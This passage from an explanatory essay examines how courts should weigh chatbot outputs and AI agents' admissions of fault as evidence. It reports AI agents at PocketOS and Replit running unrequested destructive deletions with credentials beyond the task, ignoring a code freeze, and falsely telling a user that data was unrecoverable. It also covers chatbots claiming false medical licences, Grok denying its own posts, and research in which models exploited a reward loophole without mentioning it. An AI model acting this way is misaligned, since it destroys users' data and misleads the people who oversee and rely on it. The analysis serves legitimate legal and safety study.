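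How much the dispute matters depends on what the newspaper is trying to prove. The exhibit is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the articles. Even one success in 20,000 attempts would be hard to explain otherwise, because a model can't produce several hundred words of a particular journalist's prose by luck. But the exhibit is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was taking readers away from the Times, since few people who already have the opening of an old article will make thousands of attempts to get the rest. The paywall conversation is better evidence of that because real readers might well try it.

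Copyright owners have long used test customers. In Olan Mills v. Linn Photo (1994), a portrait company sent an investigator to a photo lab to order copies of the company's copyrighted pictures. The lab argued that the company had in effect authorised the copying, but a federal appeals court held that the copies were infringements. The investigator ordered copies as any customer would, whereas OpenAI complains that the newspaper made requests that ordinary users don't make.

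In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to continue, including a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users. He accepted the Times's examples as enough to make infringement by other people plausible. Judges assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, so he did not have to work out how many attempts the Times had made to get those examples.

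A sample of real conversations would be much better evidence of what users receive. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. An earlier, separate order had required OpenAI to preserve chats it would have deleted. The publishers wanted the sample partly to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Even if that is right, the remaining 0.01% would be 2,000 conversations that were not written for a lawsuit, compared with the newspaper's 100 examples.

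### An accusation that its only reader did not believe

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When he pasted in passages from the complaint, the summary was accurate. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. It replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again it invented a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters.

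Unlike the investigator in Pennsylvania, Riehl was not collecting evidence against anyone. But he had the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. He never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025.

Judge Tracie Cason gave several reasons, any of which could have defeated the claim. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and its earlier statement that it could not open the link. Walters had shown neither that OpenAI was careless nor the greater degree of fault that public figures must prove. He had also suffered no actual loss, since the only known reader did not believe the accusation.

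The judge rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a system it knew could make false statements about people, because that standard would make developers liable however careful they were. So proving that a model can produce a false accusation isn't enough to win a defamation claim. Walters's case would have been stronger if OpenAI's logs had recorded the same accusation going to fifty strangers and some of them had then stopped listening to his programme.

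### When one answer is enough

If a law forbids the statement itself, a regulator has a good argument that a single example proves the breach. The same reasoning applies when police send an underage volunteer to buy beer. A shop that sells it has broken the law, even if the volunteer didn't intend to drink the beer and staff had turned away the last fifty teenagers. Legislators write laws this way so that officials can act before anyone gets hurt, and Pennsylvania shouldn't have to wait for a depressed patient to follow Emilie's advice.

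The argument has a limit, because a persistent tester can get almost any language model to say something unlawful. If any false sentence counted, however the tester obtained it, every deployer would be breaking the law and the rule would no longer distinguish careful deployers from careless ones. A tester who instructs a chatbot to say that it is a licensed doctor, and then reports it for doing so, has gone well beyond the underage volunteer who only asks for beer. Courts could ask how closely the test resembled a conversation an ordinary user might have. Pennsylvania's test would do well by that standard, and the Replika test much less well.

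How often a chatbot claims to be licensed matters when someone has to prove harm or ask for money. A hospital trying to show that patients delayed treatment because of Emilie would need to know how many asked for advice and what they were told. According to the complaint, there had been about 45,500 user interactions with the character by 17 April 2026, but there is no figure for how many of them included a claim to be licensed. Frequency can also affect what a court orders. A filter may be enough if a chatbot claims a licence once a year, but the chatbot may need to go offline if it does so in every third conversation.

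A statement that a chatbot makes during a test can later be used in court. US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, two consumer groups, tested a Character.AI "therapist" that promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia quoted the promise to the bankruptcy court. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) counts 41 states, including Pennsylvania, that oppose the sale of user data.

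Character.AI says that it will transfer adults' chat histories to the buyer so that those users can keep using them, but that it will not transfer any data from under-18 accounts. One test is enough to show that a character on the platform made a promise that the company's plans contradict, but not that users generally confided in the chatbots because of such promises.

### One success in three attempts, or in 3,000

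Suppose two testers each publish a screenshot of a chatbot claiming to have a medical licence. One tester got the claim once in three conversations, and the other got it once in 3,000. Their screenshots could be identical, even though the two tests support very different conclusions about how often the chatbot makes the claim.

| | One success in 3 | One success in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the test | 33% | 0.033% |
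| Range for the true rate (95% confidence) | 0.8% to 91% | 0.0008% to 0.19% |
| False claims expected if 455 users ask | about 152 | about 0.15 |

The 455 users are 1% of Emilie's 45,500 interactions, a share chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. At the higher rate, more than a hundred of them would have received a false claim. At the lower rate, there is about a one in seven chance that any of them would have.

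The ranges assume that both testers decided in advance how many conversations to have. Three conversations are too few to distinguish a chatbot that almost always claims a licence from one that does so about once in a hundred. The longer test gives a much narrower range, and its upper end is only about one in 540 conversations.

Testers who stop at their first success unintentionally exaggerate the problem. If a chatbot claims to hold a licence in 1% of conversations, some testers will get that claim on their second or third attempt. If many testers each stop at the first success and estimate the rate as one divided by the number of attempts, their estimates will average about 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate.

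All these figures also depend on how the test questions are worded. If a chatbot falsely claims to have a medical licence once in 3,000 polite questions, it might still do so every time a user mentions being unable to afford a real doctor. To find out what ordinary users are told, a tester needs to use the questions they ask, ideally taken from real conversations.

### What a fair test would report

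A court, a regulator or the deployer can judge an elicited statement properly only if the tester reports how they got it. A fair report would include:

- every message in every conversation, in order, and any character description or instructions that the tester wrote;
- the number of attempts, and how the tester decided when to stop;
- the failures, including refusals and correct answers;
- the product and model version, the date, the type of account and any settings that the tester changed.

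The complaint against Character.AI quotes the most damaging sentences and describes the messages that led to some of them. It gives no full transcript, number of attempts or model version. These details may not matter for a claim that needs only one unlawful statement, but the company could reasonably ask for them before accepting that Emilie routinely behaves this way. White's test is more informative in one respect, because it names chatbots that did not claim a licence, but it omits how many times the reporter tried each one.

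Companies change their chatbots, often in response to the complaint itself, so it matters which version was tested. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI quotes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce that behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safety measures. That result is mildly reassuring about the current product but gives almost no evidence about what users saw a year earlier.

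Deployers should follow the same rules when they test their own chatbots to answer a complaint. If the sofa shop asks its chatbot for a discount ten times and shows a judge the ten refusals, it has proved little about a discount code that may appear once in a thousand conversations. The evidence would be worse if the shop had changed the system prompt first without saying so. Even a perfect account of the method can't establish whether a screenshot is genuine.

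### Whether claimants must disclose the prompts that failed

A fair report includes the chatbot outputs that don't support the case, but American litigants may be able to keep those secret. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, authors including the novelist Paul Tremblay alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on their books without permission. Their complaint included summaries of the books that ChatGPT had produced for their lawyers. OpenAI asked for all the lawyers' prompts and outputs, including any that did not support the authors' case.

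In June 2024 a magistrate judge, Robert Illman, ordered the authors to hand over the ChatGPT results they had left out of their complaint. He thought they had given up the right to withhold those results by including the favourable ones. OpenAI had a sensible reason for asking, because a good summary is less impressive if ChatGPT produced it after fifty bad ones, and nobody could tell from the complaint alone whether that had happened.

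In August 2024 the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed most of that order. American law strongly protects lawyers' private thinking about a case, and she found that the prompts revealed that thinking because the lawyers had chosen how to question ChatGPT. The authors had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint, but not the unsuccessful prompts.

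The decision gives lawyers important protection. If they had to reveal every failed test, they might test less, and the other side could follow their thinking from one prompt to the next. But the ruling also makes it easier to present an unusual output as a typical one. OpenAI could run the disclosed prompts itself and report how often they worked, but its tests can't show how many attempts the lawyers made, and it may have changed the model since.

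Claimants may still have to give up that secrecy if they want to prove a rate. In American federal courts, a party that calls an expert witness must normally disclose the facts and data the expert considered, which would include the failures in the expert's own test. It is less clear what an official investigator would have to disclose. William King, an investigator at the Pennsylvania Department of State, verified the complaint's facts, and if he testified, Character.AI's lawyers could ask how many characters the department had tried before Emilie. The state might object that its lawyers had planned the test. If it then refused to give a number, Character.AI could point out that the court could not tell one success in three attempts from one in 3,000.

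## What an AI system's admission of fault is worth

Users also question AI systems about their own conduct, usually just after a system has damaged something, and the system often admits fault. When an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, it replied "You're right to be angry" and blamed its own carelessness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. These replies read like an employee's confession, and some users treat them as one when they blame the company that supplied the agent.

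### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine programming task for the company. The agent came from Cursor, the coding tool whose support chatbot had invented a device limit a year earlier, and ran on the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

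To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one command with the volume's identifier, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live customer database.

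The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had also asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent quoted a rule in capitals against guessing and wrote, "that's exactly what I did". It said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had not checked this or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a second rule, against destructive commands, and added, "I violated every principle I was given".

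Crane published the reply in a long post on X on 25 April. The post had more than 6.8 million views five days later, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane called the reply "the agent on the record, in writing" and used it against Cursor, whose documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because its system deleted live data on a single unconfirmed command and kept customers' backups in the same volume as the data. He also wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

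Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". On Sunday he and Crane got in touch directly, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026) that much of the delay came from a support engineer who thought someone was already working on the ticket (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). PocketOS used the three-month-old backup only temporarily, though Chandler writes that the company ended up with it. Railway's Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Crane confirmed the recovery on X. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

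### Checking the confession

Some of the agent's claims are easy to check against other evidence, and others would need logs that nobody has published.

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Crane says the same; the full transcript would settle it |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | None published |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | None published; a log of the pages it opened would settle it |
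| It had a rule against destructive git commands | Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules |
| Deleting a volume is irreversible | False in this case, since Railway recovered the data |

The agent also confessed to more than the quoted rule supports. The rule covered commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, and gave examples such as overwriting a shared copy. The agent had sent its command to Railway, not to git. A person accused of breaking that rule might well have pointed this out. The agent instead argued that deleting a database was far worse than the rule's examples. That is a fair moral point, but it means the agent's confession to breaking "every principle" is a poor guide to which instructions it broke.

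The agent's admission also left out most of what made the mistake so damaging. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume at once. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route, which would have protected the data despite the agent's wrong guess.

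Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Many users on X thought Crane could be just as much to blame, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent's confession does not help divide the blame between these companies, because it attributes fault only to the agent. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks why anyone would expect a chatbot that had just played a role in a major mistake to apportion fault accurately. Its writer adds that such a forceful confession would make them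 worry that they had made the mistake themselves.

A human's admission after a similar accident is much more useful. In March 2026 a Claude agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. According to Chandler, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and let it carry out steps he should have done himself. Grigorev knew what he had delegated, and the admission embarrassed him, so he had little reason to invent it. An agent loses nothing by admitting fault because it has no job or money at stake, and the companies behind it bear the consequences.

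### Where the explanation comes from

When Crane asked his question, the software gave it to the model along with the conversation so far, which would normally include the instructions, the command and its result. The model then produced a likely continuation, just as it would for any other message. Many current models write out some reasoning before they act, and the model can read that text later if it is still in the input, but some systems remove it between turns. The calculations that turned the input into a command are not recorded in words, so the model cannot look them up later.

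Much of the PocketOS confession could therefore have come from anyone who read the same conversation. A deployer can test this by giving a different model the transcript, telling it that it ran the command, and asking why. If the second model gives much the same confession, the first probably contains no knowledge of why the command was run beyond what the transcript shows.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did you ignore your rules?" assumes that the agent ignored them, and language models tend to accept a question's premise for the same reasons they agree with customers about discounts. They are even more likely to apologise when the user is angry. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also mentions sycophancy when discussing the agent's apologetic language.

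An admission is useful evidence of fault only if an agent at fault is more likely to make it than one that isn't. Suppose that, when an angry user accuses them, 95% of agents at fault say they were at fault, and so do 80% of the others. Someone who had put the chance of fault at 50% should raise it only to 54% after an admission. If a neutral question gets an admission from 60% of agents at fault and 10% of the others, the same person should raise it from 50% to 86%. These rates are invented, but they show why anyone judging an AI system's admission needs to see the question that prompted it.

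### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, an agent on the AI coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders and was trying out the platform. He had declared a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and panicking when it got empty results. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and that the agent, when asked to rate its failure, gave it 95 out of 100.

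The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, because Replit could not roll back a database and the agent had destroyed every version. Lemkin then found that the rollback did work, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. The false claim that the data was lost was the most dangerous part of the agent's account, because a customer who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand, or sued for the cost of doing so.

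Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. So the agent was right that it had deleted the data but wrong about whether anyone could reverse it. Its claim to have "panicked instead of thinking" is harder to assess. The logs could contain a query that returned nothing and the destructive command the agent then ran, but no entry would correspond to panic. The training text is full of accounts by people who panicked when things went wrong, so a model could easily write "I panicked" whatever happened inside it.

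Sean Goedecke writes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed the agent hard and eventually had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit mistakes is a bad idea. It is also a bad way to collect evidence, because each admission stays in the conversation and makes another one more likely. By the time the agent wrote the apology, the conversation already contained several pages of its admissions.

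### Grok's apology

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. Another user then asked it to write a heartfelt apology explaining what had happened. Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, called it a failure in safeguards and added that xAI was reviewing the matter. Several news outlets reported the regret and the review as Grok's or xAI's response to the scandal.

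Someone else asked Grok for a defiant non-apology, and it wrote that the image was just pixels and that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off. When journalists emailed xAI itself, they received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

Grok had produced both remorse and contempt about the same image, and the main difference was what the user had asked for. Neither post was evidence of xAI's attitude. Journalists could check the apology's claim that Grok had generated the image, which people had seen on X. But the claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards was about the company's plans, and Grok could have invented it as easily as the sofa shop's chatbot invented a discount.

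Grok's denials have been no more reliable. In July 2025 it told users that a screenshot of one of its posts, written as if it were Musk, was fake. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that the journalist Kat Tenbarge had a screen recording that proved the post was real. A month later X briefly suspended Grok's account, and Grok gave users several conflicting reasons for the suspension. An organisation therefore can't clear itself by asking its chatbot whether the chatbot said something.

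### Experiments on self-explanation

Researchers can sometimes find out how a model produced an answer and compare that with the model's explanation. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of calculations estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added the ones and carried the 1, which is the method taught in school but not the one it had used.

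Another Anthropic team, led by Yanda Chen, ran a larger test in 2025. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned marks for wrong answers. The models used the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the test they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, and an account written afterwards for an angry customer is unlikely to be more reliable.

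Models do have some access to their own workings, though. In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey found the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as "bread", added that pattern to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best-performing models tested, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings, and almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

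A second experiment by Lindsey more closely resembles an accusation. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for having said it. So the model was using some information about its earlier state, not just the transcript, but it did not detect that Lindsey had tampered with that state.

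Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found that models can describe some of their preferences quite well. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options, such as different flats or different loans, according to weights that they never told it. It might, for example, give natural light twice as much weight as quiet. When they asked how much each feature mattered to it, its answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true weights, and further training on explaining itself raised this to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.5 is much better than chance, but it means that the answers account for only a quarter of the variation in the weights, which makes them a poor basis for deciding who pays for a deleted database.

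Other experiments measure how readily models admit mistakes they did not make. In a 2023 study led by Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged three newer models on mathematical and medical questions, and the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases. Challenges that cited a source caused the most such changes. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but in the persona tests by Deng and colleagues, models in 2026 still gave up good answers under pressure.

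These tests concern answers to questions, not actions. An agent accused of deleting a file can look for the command in its transcript, so it may be better at resisting false accusations about what it did than about why it did it.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to make more reliable admissions. In work published in December 2025, its researchers had a version of GPT-5 Thinking answer a request and then write a separate confession about whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut could not lower the model's reward for the original answer. The researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, except that it keeps any reward from the misbehaviour and earns a second one for reporting it.

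*OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, a Slashdot post quoting MIT Technology Review, reports that the model admitted bad behaviour most of the time. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model broke no instruction. If it had broken instructions in 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 44% of its violations. A company facing a claim would also want to know how often the model confesses to something it didn't do.

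OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* says the training works even when nobody can tell the model whether it broke a rule, because it rewards the model for an evidence-backed account of what it believes it did. That makes the method practical, but an honest account can still be false. Replit's agent, for example, may have had no information that rollback was possible, in which case even an honest confession would have been wrong.

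A trained confession would still be better evidence than what Crane and Lemkin obtained. The model would write one after every task, in response to the same neutral request, so an investigator could compare the confession for the disastrous task with thousands of ordinary ones. Nobody has shown that the replies to Crane, Lemkin or the Grok users came from a model trained this way.

### When the deployer has advertised reliability

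Crane could reply that companies sell coding agents as systems that understand a programmer's instructions and can explain their work. Customers read those explanations every day when deciding whether to accept a change to their code. It seems unfair for a company like Cursor to encourage that trust and then dismiss an explanation as random text when it becomes embarrassing. The court in Hamm used a similar argument against Aesthetify.

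This is a good argument about who should pay when a customer relies on an explanation. If Lemkin had believed that rollback was impossible and hired someone to rebuild the database, Replit would have struggled to argue that he should have known not to trust its agent. A company that advertised its agent's confessions as accurate would be in an even weaker position.

But advertising can't make an explanation true. Crane's complaint is that Cursor promised to stop destructive commands and let one through, and his evidence is the documentation and the command itself. The confession makes the story more vivid but adds little to the case. Cursor would also need to do more than call the confession unreliable. If it has logs that show what happened and won't produce them, people may reasonably suspect that the confession is close to the truth.

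### How much weight to give an admission

An AI agent's admission of fault is weak evidence of why something happened, and weaker evidence of who was to blame. The agent can't look up the reasons for what it did, it tends to agree with its accuser, and it often knows little about the other companies' systems. A letter like Aesthetify's, in which the company conceded that its chatbot's answers were wrong, deserves much more weight because the company's staff could investigate before writing it. Whether a court would treat the agent's words as the company's own statement is a separate legal question.

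Admissions are better evidence of which instructions the model had in its input, because language models copy text well. A long, exact quotation that matches the deployer's records is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the model may have seen a published system prompt during training. Without the records, a quotation is only a lead. In May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci the text of an alleged change to its system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust this. xAI then announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. Grok was right that there had been a change, but readers could not have known that from its output alone.

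An admission is most useful for working out which logs to ask for. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed, so an investigator should look for any reasoning it wrote before the deletion command and check whether it mentioned the live database. The agent also wrote that it had not read the documentation. A list of the pages and files it opened would confirm or refute this, and would show when it found the token. Railway's records would show what the token permitted and exactly when the deletion ran. If the investigator also questions the agent, "List the commands you ran and the files you opened" is a better request than "Why did you do it?", because the investigator can check every item in the answer against the log.

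## Proving in a dispute what the chatbot said

The sofa customer says the shop's chatbot gave them a code for 40% off, and the shop denies it. A judge has to decide what the chatbot said before applying the law of contract or misrepresentation. The judge will want to know whether the customer's transcript is genuine and complete, and what it can prove. Admitting evidence only means agreeing to consider it, so a judge can admit a screenshot and still give it little or no weight.

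### Is the transcript genuine?

Authentication means showing that a piece of evidence is what the person presenting it claims it is. To clear this first step in an American federal court, a customer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the screenshot genuine, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a). The customer's testimony that they had the conversation and took the screenshot will normally be enough. In larger English civil claims, the parties formally exchange documents in a process called disclosure. A party that receives a document this way is treated as accepting that it is genuine unless it gives notice that it wants the document proved. A shop that doesn't give this notice may lose the chance to argue that the screenshot is fake.

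A customer can also easily forge a chat by typing over the text in a web browser. The browser displays the new words in the shop's font, beside its logo, and the customer takes an ordinary screenshot. An expert who examines the screenshot for signs of editing will find none, because the customer changed the page before taking it. Reloading the page removes the false text, so a screen recording is much better evidence if it shows the customer reloading the page and the code still there. A copy that the shop's system emailed to the customer is better still, because the email provider may hold one too.

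A forged screenshot can contain mistakes that expose it. In Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center, a former hospital employee in New York suing for sexual harassment produced a picture of text messages supposedly from her supervisor, displayed on her old iPhone 5. The hospital's expert noticed that an emoji in the picture had a design from software too new to run on that phone. The court dismissed her case in 2021, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2023. A deployer can look for similar errors, such as a greeting that its chatbot didn't start using until a month after the date on the screenshot.

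Without such clues, people are poor at telling genuine material from AI-generated material. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training did not help. With text, they were too quick to dismiss genuine passages as fabricated. The study fits chatbot disputes imperfectly, because a genuine transcript is itself partly AI-generated and the question is whether the shop's chatbot generated that part. But it is a good reason not to let a judge's impression of a screenshot settle the matter, since a wrong impression could harm an honest customer as much as the shop.

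The shop can't win by pointing out that anyone can fake a screenshot. In United States v. Peterson (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easy it is to fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and an appeal court upheld the refusal because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Some lawyers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that dishonest people gain from general doubt about evidence.

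Few published decisions have depended on a chatbot transcript. Air Canada and Aesthetify both lost, but each had conceded that its chatbot's answers were wrong, so neither could call the transcript a forgery.

### Is anything missing?

A genuine screenshot can still mislead. The customer who wanted 80% off could have captured only the message containing the discount, not the earlier one about a theoretical order. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the court also consider any other part that fairness requires. Since 2023 it can do so even if the missing part would otherwise be inadmissible hearsay.

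That right is of little use to a shop that kept no copy of the conversation. It can ask the customer to scroll up on their phone, but many chat windows clear when the session ends. Even a complete transcript of one conversation leaves out any earlier ones in which the customer tried and failed to get a discount.

### Using the chatbot's words without believing them

Hearsay is a statement that somebody made outside the current hearing, offered as evidence that it is true. American courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. If a neighbour told the customer that the shop was selling sofas for £720, the customer could not normally repeat this in an American court to prove the price, and the neighbour would have to testify instead.

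The chatbot's offer is different, because the customer isn't asking the court to believe it. The words "I accept your offer" form a contract whether or not the speaker is sincere, so a witness can report them simply to prove that the person said them. "This sofa is yours for £720" works the same way. In a misrepresentation claim, the customer's complaint is that the chatbot's statement was false. Pennsylvania likewise wants to prove that the character Emilie claimed a medical licence, not that she had one. In all these cases the chatbot's words are the act complained of, so the hearsay rule does not keep them out.

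An AI admission is harder to use. Jer Crane would be offering the coding agent's "that's exactly what I did" to prove that it had guessed before deleting his company's database, so the truth of the words would matter. Yet the American hearsay rule probably doesn't apply here either. Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does, and an AI system is not a person. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee on evidence rules, gives a more practical reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

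Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School sees a gap in the rules of evidence because no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to admit the useful ones.

Bellin's proposal would make Rule 801(d)(2) much more important to deployers. Under this rule, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it. Neither is a statement by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject, or by its agent or employee about a matter within their job. The Air Canada representative's admission would fall under this rule in an American court. At present, a claimant doesn't need the rule to use a chatbot's words, because they probably aren't hearsay. If Bellin's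 proposal became law, claimants would argue that the chatbot was the deployer's agent, so that the rule covered its statements.

Courts should be slow to accept that argument for confessions, because they admit opposing-party statements without any test of reliability. The usual justification is that a company can hardly complain about having no chance to cross-examine itself, and that it can call its employee to explain what they meant. It can't put a chatbot on the stand to do the same. Treating a chatbot's offer as the shop's own, because the shop chose to sell through it, is also quite different from treating a model's account of why it deleted a database as the company's considered view.

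Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English courts do not exclude civil evidence just because it is hearsay, so a judge would read the agent's confession and decide how much weight to give it.

### The stalled American rules on AI evidence

Furman's committee has spent three years considering whether AI requires new rules of evidence. Its main proposal, Rule 707, began as an attempt to close a loophole. An expert witness who relies on an AI system has to show that the system is reliable, but a technician who presses a button and prints the result may not have to. The original draft applied the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

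The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence". The new version would require advance notice to the other side. It would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, although convincing validation tests could be enough in exceptional cases. The committee did not put this version forward, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June.

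Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the drafts were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

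Rule 707 would make little difference to the sofa dispute even if it passed. It covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it, and a discount code is not an expert opinion. The rule could affect AI admissions, such as an agent's explanation of why a database failed. That explanation looks a lot like an engineer's report, so Crane would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the agent's account of its own conduct is reliable. Given how models performed in the experiments on self-explanation, the expert would find that hard to do.

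The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on evidence fabricated with generative AI, to keep in reserve. A party claiming that an item of evidence was fabricated would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The committee saw no need to act yet because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

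The draft leaves an odd gap in chatbot disputes because it applies only to fabrication by generative AI. It would cover a fake chat window made with an image generator, but not an identical picture made by typing over the text in a browser. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's proposal is similarly limited to evidence generated or altered by AI. It would be simpler to apply the same test to any digital forgery. Ontario is working on its own civil rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the text was due in November.

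### The English presumption that computers work

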